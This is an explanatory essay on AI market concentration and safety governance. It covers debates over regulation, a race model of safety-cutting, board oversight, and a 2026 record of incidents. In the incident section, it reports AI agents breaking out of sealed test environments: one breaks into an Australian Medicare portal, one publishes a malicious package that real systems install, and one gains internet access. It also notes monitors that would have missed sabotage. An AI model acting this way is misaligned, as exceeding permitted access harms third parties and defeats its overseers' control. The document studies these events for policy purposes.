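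Erickson, who makes the most detailed case, argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs more easily than a start-up, whereas product liability grows with what a product does. He notes that Amodei's essay didn't mention liability, which he thinks would cost Anthropic more than audits. His economic reasoning is sound, although a lawsuit can also ruin a small company, as happened to Ross Intelligence. The omission is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to rely more on liability.

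Erickson also observes that Anthropic's investors fund groups that demand regulation. He names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. He also says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it. The investors' ties to these groups are a good reason to ask who pays an evaluator. But Moskovitz's foundation was funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so the original motive can't have been to protect the investment.

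From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah and Sacks are both suspicious of the companies' support for regulation, but they disagree about almost everything that should follow from it. If that support discredits a rule, Sacks can argue for no rule and Noah for a stricter one that officials write themselves.

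### What Anthropic answered

Clark called Sacks's 2025 attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei published a longer reply, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, since it sold its models to tens of thousands of them.

This is true of start-ups that build on Claude, because Anthropic does well when its customers do. But Anthropic would gain if a start-up trying to train a better model than Claude failed. Amodei's answer is therefore convincing about most start-ups, but not about the few that matter most for claim 3, that rivals become less able to compete. The exemption helps those few only until they cross the threshold.

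*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage. Software companies' restraint may not carry over to AI, where far fewer companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

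### Why positions reveal so little about motive

Suppose a large developer is equally likely to be trying to block rivals, trying to forestall stricter rules, or sincere. It then endorses a transparency law that costs little to comply with. If a company trying to block rivals would do so 60 percent of the time, one trying to forestall stricter rules 70 percent and a sincere one 90 percent, the probabilities of the three motives change only slightly, to 27, 32 and 41 percent. Opposition to a bill with high compliance costs, such as SB 1047, is more informative. If the corresponding chances of opposing it are 30, 80 and 30 percent, the probability of forestalling rises from 33 to 57 percent, again starting from equal odds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one unpopular decision can be more informative than several popular ones.

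Companies also choose their public positions knowing that people will interpret them. Wei and colleagues cite reports that developers who support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. People within a single company may also have all three motives. OpenAI's president, for example, funded one side of the campaign while some of its employees funded the other.

The records of OpenAI, Google and Meta fit forestalling best. All three resisted the demanding bill, and OpenAI and Meta accepted a weaker one once it was law. Anthropic's record fits conviction better, because it now asks for a power to block models, including its own. But it can probably bear strict rules more easily than most developers, since it already employs many safety researchers and markets itself to businesses as the careful choice. A rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be a better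 test of its motives, and none of the bills in the table clearly did that.

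## Models and incident records: safety when fewer firms make the decisions

Amodei wanted the major developers to slow down together because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Three companies can probably agree to do that more easily than thirty. A rule that keeps newcomers out might therefore make AI safer even as it protects the established companies. Having fewer firms make safety decisions, listed as a harm in claim 4, might then be an advantage.

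### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

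A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its hostility toward that rival. At a hostility of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, hostility is 1, the maximum capability is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25,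 half of what it would be if both took every precaution.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of hostility and the number of teams, capped at 1. Five teams in the same position would choose 0.2. The table uses the model's formulas to compare this case with two others in which teams know more. In the middle columns, hostility is 1 and the maximum capability is also 1, so skill counts for no more than recklessness. In the last two columns, the maximum capability is 6 and hostility is 0.5.

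| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | 5 teams | 2 teams, skill matters more | 5 teams, skill matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and the winner among five teams is seldom weak. Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if hostility is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind. Today's developers publish test scores for their models but keep unreleased ones secret, so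 they are somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

In the first example, going from four teams to three would lower the chance of disaster from 75 to 67 percent. Lowering hostility from 1 to 0.75 would have the same effect without removing a team. Agreements, shared research and cross-ownership, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, could all make losing matter less to a company. The model therefore supports cooperation at least as much as it supports a market with fewer companies.

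The model also leaves out customers who would refuse an unsafe product and regulators who would forbid one. In the model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution because it gains nothing by rushing. A real monopolist might still skip precautions to save money, or because it didn't know it needed them.

### What rivals are good for

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which Western countries merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Merging would end the race among Western companies, leave fewer security systems for a spy to break into, and allow the combined project to spend more on protecting them.

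But the project would be a more attractive target, and China might respond by merging its own efforts. Forethought, a research organization, also points out that competition can improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Forethought worries most about political power. A single project would face no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Insiders could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The government would work closely with the project, so the two would be less able to check each other. Lawmakers could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could repeal that requirement. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm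 than good, though it warns against confidence in either direction. In a later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought looks for a form of centralization that avoids some of these dangers.

Most of these arguments are about going from several developers to one. In the race model, the first rival adds the most risk. With the numbers from the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent when a second team joins, but only from 75 to 80 percent when a fifth does. Rules that cut the number of frontier developers from five to three would have smaller effects, good and bad, than the debate about a single project suggests.

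Several developers are also less likely to all overlook the same flaw. If each of two companies has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a flaw, both overlook it 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they use the same methods. The second company is a useful check only if it tells the first what it finds. But having more developers also makes an accident more likely. If each has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 14 percent with three developers and 26 percent with six.

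### What happened in 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests, and within a day it had found three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April.

The table lists this and the year's other main episodes.

| Decision | Who made it | Who knew | Who could have overruled it |
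|---|---|---|---|
| When to tell Australia about a break-in | OpenAI | OpenAI by August 12; Australian staff from September 11 | No outsider, since none knew |
| Whether to disclose three break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic from July 24; its testing partner and the victims it could reach from July 27 | Nobody, though those it told could have gone public |
| Pausing training in August and September | OpenAI | OpenAI, until it announced the pauses | Its board; perhaps the US government |
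| Dropping the commitment to pause alone | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public | Its board |
| Reporting a failure in a British test | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, then the public from August 4 | The British government |

#### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. On June 19 the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard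 about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the break-in. The 83-day delay involved a failure of monitoring and a failure of candor. OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, but for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the victim.

Competition is a weak explanation for the silence. OpenAI may have feared losing customers to Anthropic, but a monopolist would also have reason to avoid angering a government. A legal deadline would have helped whatever the motive. If a 15-day deadline like California's had run from August 12, Australia would have heard two weeks earlier. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. This suggests the harm was limited, but it also shows how much Australia depended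 on OpenAI's own account.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these cases and publishing them. Nobody outside the company can tell how many others it found and left out.

#### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three break-ins. In each, Anthropic had told the model to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network that was supposed to have no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests, left the internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without OpenAI's disclosure the break-ins might have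 stayed unknown for much longer.

This is the clearest evidence in the 2026 record that having more than one developer can improve safety, and it also shows how competition affects the way companies describe their failures. Anthropic's July post listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and described its own as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its makers intend. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thought the models had ignored evidence and acted recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed.

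A company with no rivals would have had less reason to search or to make a flattering comparison. Here the search did more good than the comparison did harm, because Anthropic corrected the comparison within weeks.

The same partner built the tests in which all four incidents happened, making its environments a single point of failure. Adding developers does little to protect against a supplier's mistakes if they all use that supplier. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which look for sabotage and reckless behavior after a run has ended, would have missed the worst incident because they accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

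The nonprofit evaluator METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. These terms are generous for a voluntary arrangement, but METR can't compel Anthropic to cooperate.

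#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after finding failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

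A later pause, from September 20 to October 1, affected both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

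OpenAI stopped while its rivals kept going, which a simple reading of the race model would not predict, although the model does allow a leader to be careful when the second team is far behind. If open-weight developers are four months behind, as Erickson estimates, a pause of about 12 days used up about a tenth of OpenAI's lead over them. The same pause was riskier against Anthropic, which may have been level with OpenAI. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI said the pause set it back competitively and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

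Pausing training may have cost OpenAI less than it appears. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If its training chips could also run models for customers, the pause would have freed some for that use. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, and the several break-ins it had just suffered were reason enough. Siddiqui also reports that Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

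#### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Competition explains this decision better than it explains any other. In the race model, a team that alone promises full safety mostly lets a less careful team win, so both a sincere developer and a greedy one would avoid such a promise.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic considered its commitment to safety unchanged and believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In April, it had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month because it was building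 them faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10 percent of the environments.

So Anthropic paused even though it had not committed to doing so. In February it gave up a standard that outsiders could hold it to the next time, when pausing might cost more. It now wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together, which would restore such a standard if the companies could agree on one.

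#### A government tester

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, decides what to publish about its tests without depending on a company. On August 4 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so government testers can also cause incidents.

Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of practices. Most of the practices are sensible, such as checking that a test environment is sealed. Still, a developer that can suspend its outside testers and set conditions for their work has a power no bank has over its inspectors. Competition explains little of the pause, since Anthropic had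 an obvious safety reason to stop the tests.

### Why the incidents cannot be counted

These episodes don't show whether a market with more developers would have been safer, because there was only one market. Even comparing companies within it is difficult. OpenAI has published more incidents than Anthropic, but the two companies searched different records and used their own definitions.

The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how much it tests. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An equally careless start-up that had run only 1,000 similar tests would expect to find 0.04, so it would almost always find none and look safer than Anthropic only because it was smaller. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, many from ordinary training and other low-risk work, and found nothing else as serious. A small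 developer could hardly afford a search on that scale.

A developer that reports no incidents may be safe, lucky or secretive. Rewarding low incident counts would encourage all developers to look less hard for incidents. An outside body that defined what counts as an incident and could inspect every developer's records would make it possible to compare them.

### Who has the last word inside a company

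OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, describes how decisions about safeguards are normally made. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The people who run the business therefore decide first, and the board can correct a mistake only after noticing it.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study what happens when a board does intervene. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors, but people the investors did not choose have some power to put a mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company with this arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors tried to end sales in Israel against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever then gave the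 Israeli seller permanent rights.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal authority to remove him and apparently acted at least partly over safety. Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the business, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the other board members were leaving. Several of the researchers most concerned with safety later left to start competing companies.

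Competition worked against the board here, because the employees' threat was credible only as long as a rich company was ready to hire them all. In a market with a single developer, they would have had nowhere comparable to go, and the board might have won. That would have made AI safer only if the board was right, which nobody has established. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the board's motives are uncertain. Three companies are also a very small sample for a general rule. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

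Since OpenAI restructured in 2025, its foundation has been able to appoint and replace all of the company's directors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that the foundation's safety committee can also veto safety-related decisions. But nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling their own decisions.

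The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, but Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the Trust's powers. This makes a sudden revolt by the trustees less likely, but it also gives them reason to back down when safety is expensive. Their paper predates Anthropic's stock market listing, which gave the founders' company a narrow majority of the vote on general matters. If the kill switch still exists and counts votes the same way, the founders would have the strongest hold on the Trust because they could block the kill switch's use, though they would need other stockholders to trigger it.

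Fried and Reiter also doubt that such guardians do much good if only one or two companies have them, because competitors will take the business those companies refuse. Google, the third dominant developer, has no comparable arrangement. A concentrated market makes it easier to imagine guardians at every leading company, but only a law or a joint agreement is likely to put them there.

### A public regulator in a private market

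How many companies sell AI is a separate question from how many bodies have authority over its safety. American airlines after 1978 competed freely under a single safety regulator. Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the reverse, since a few companies dominate the market and each still makes most of its own safety decisions, even under the White House Accord.

Suppose a regulator in the race model's first example could measure safety and required a level of at least 0.9. Both teams would choose exactly 0.9, because each would prefer to go lower, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 10 percent. The chance would also be 10 percent with five teams, so keeping competitors out would add nothing to safety once the rule applied to everyone.

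If the regulator couldn't reach one of the two teams, that team would choose a safety level of about 0.75 and win 64 percent of the time. The chance of disaster would be about 20 percent, twice as high as with full coverage but much lower than with no rule. This result is a serious argument for covering foreign and open-weight developers, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting to protect OpenAI. The result also suggests that a rule with gaps can be worth having.

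Safety is hard to measure. Anthropic did not learn from its own pre-release tests how Mythos 5 would behave, and a regulator would start with less knowledge than Anthropic had. Having fewer companies to oversee would make the regulator's work easier in some ways. Placing 20 inspectors at each company would take 60 people for three companies and 600 for 30. But a regulator with only three companies to learn from would find it harder to notice a mistake that all three were making, and shutting one of them down would disrupt far more customers.

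A single regulator could also misjudge every developer at once, or use its power for political ends. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how informally the American government can already use such power. Outside evaluators with guaranteed access, and regulators in more than one country, would reduce dependence on any one official's judgment.

Australia may soon provide an example. Information Age reports that the Medicare break-in has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of the dominant developers is Australian, so the government has no national champion to protect. It could require any company whose agent breaks into an Australian system to report the break-in within days. That would give the public more authority over safety without deciding which developers may compete.
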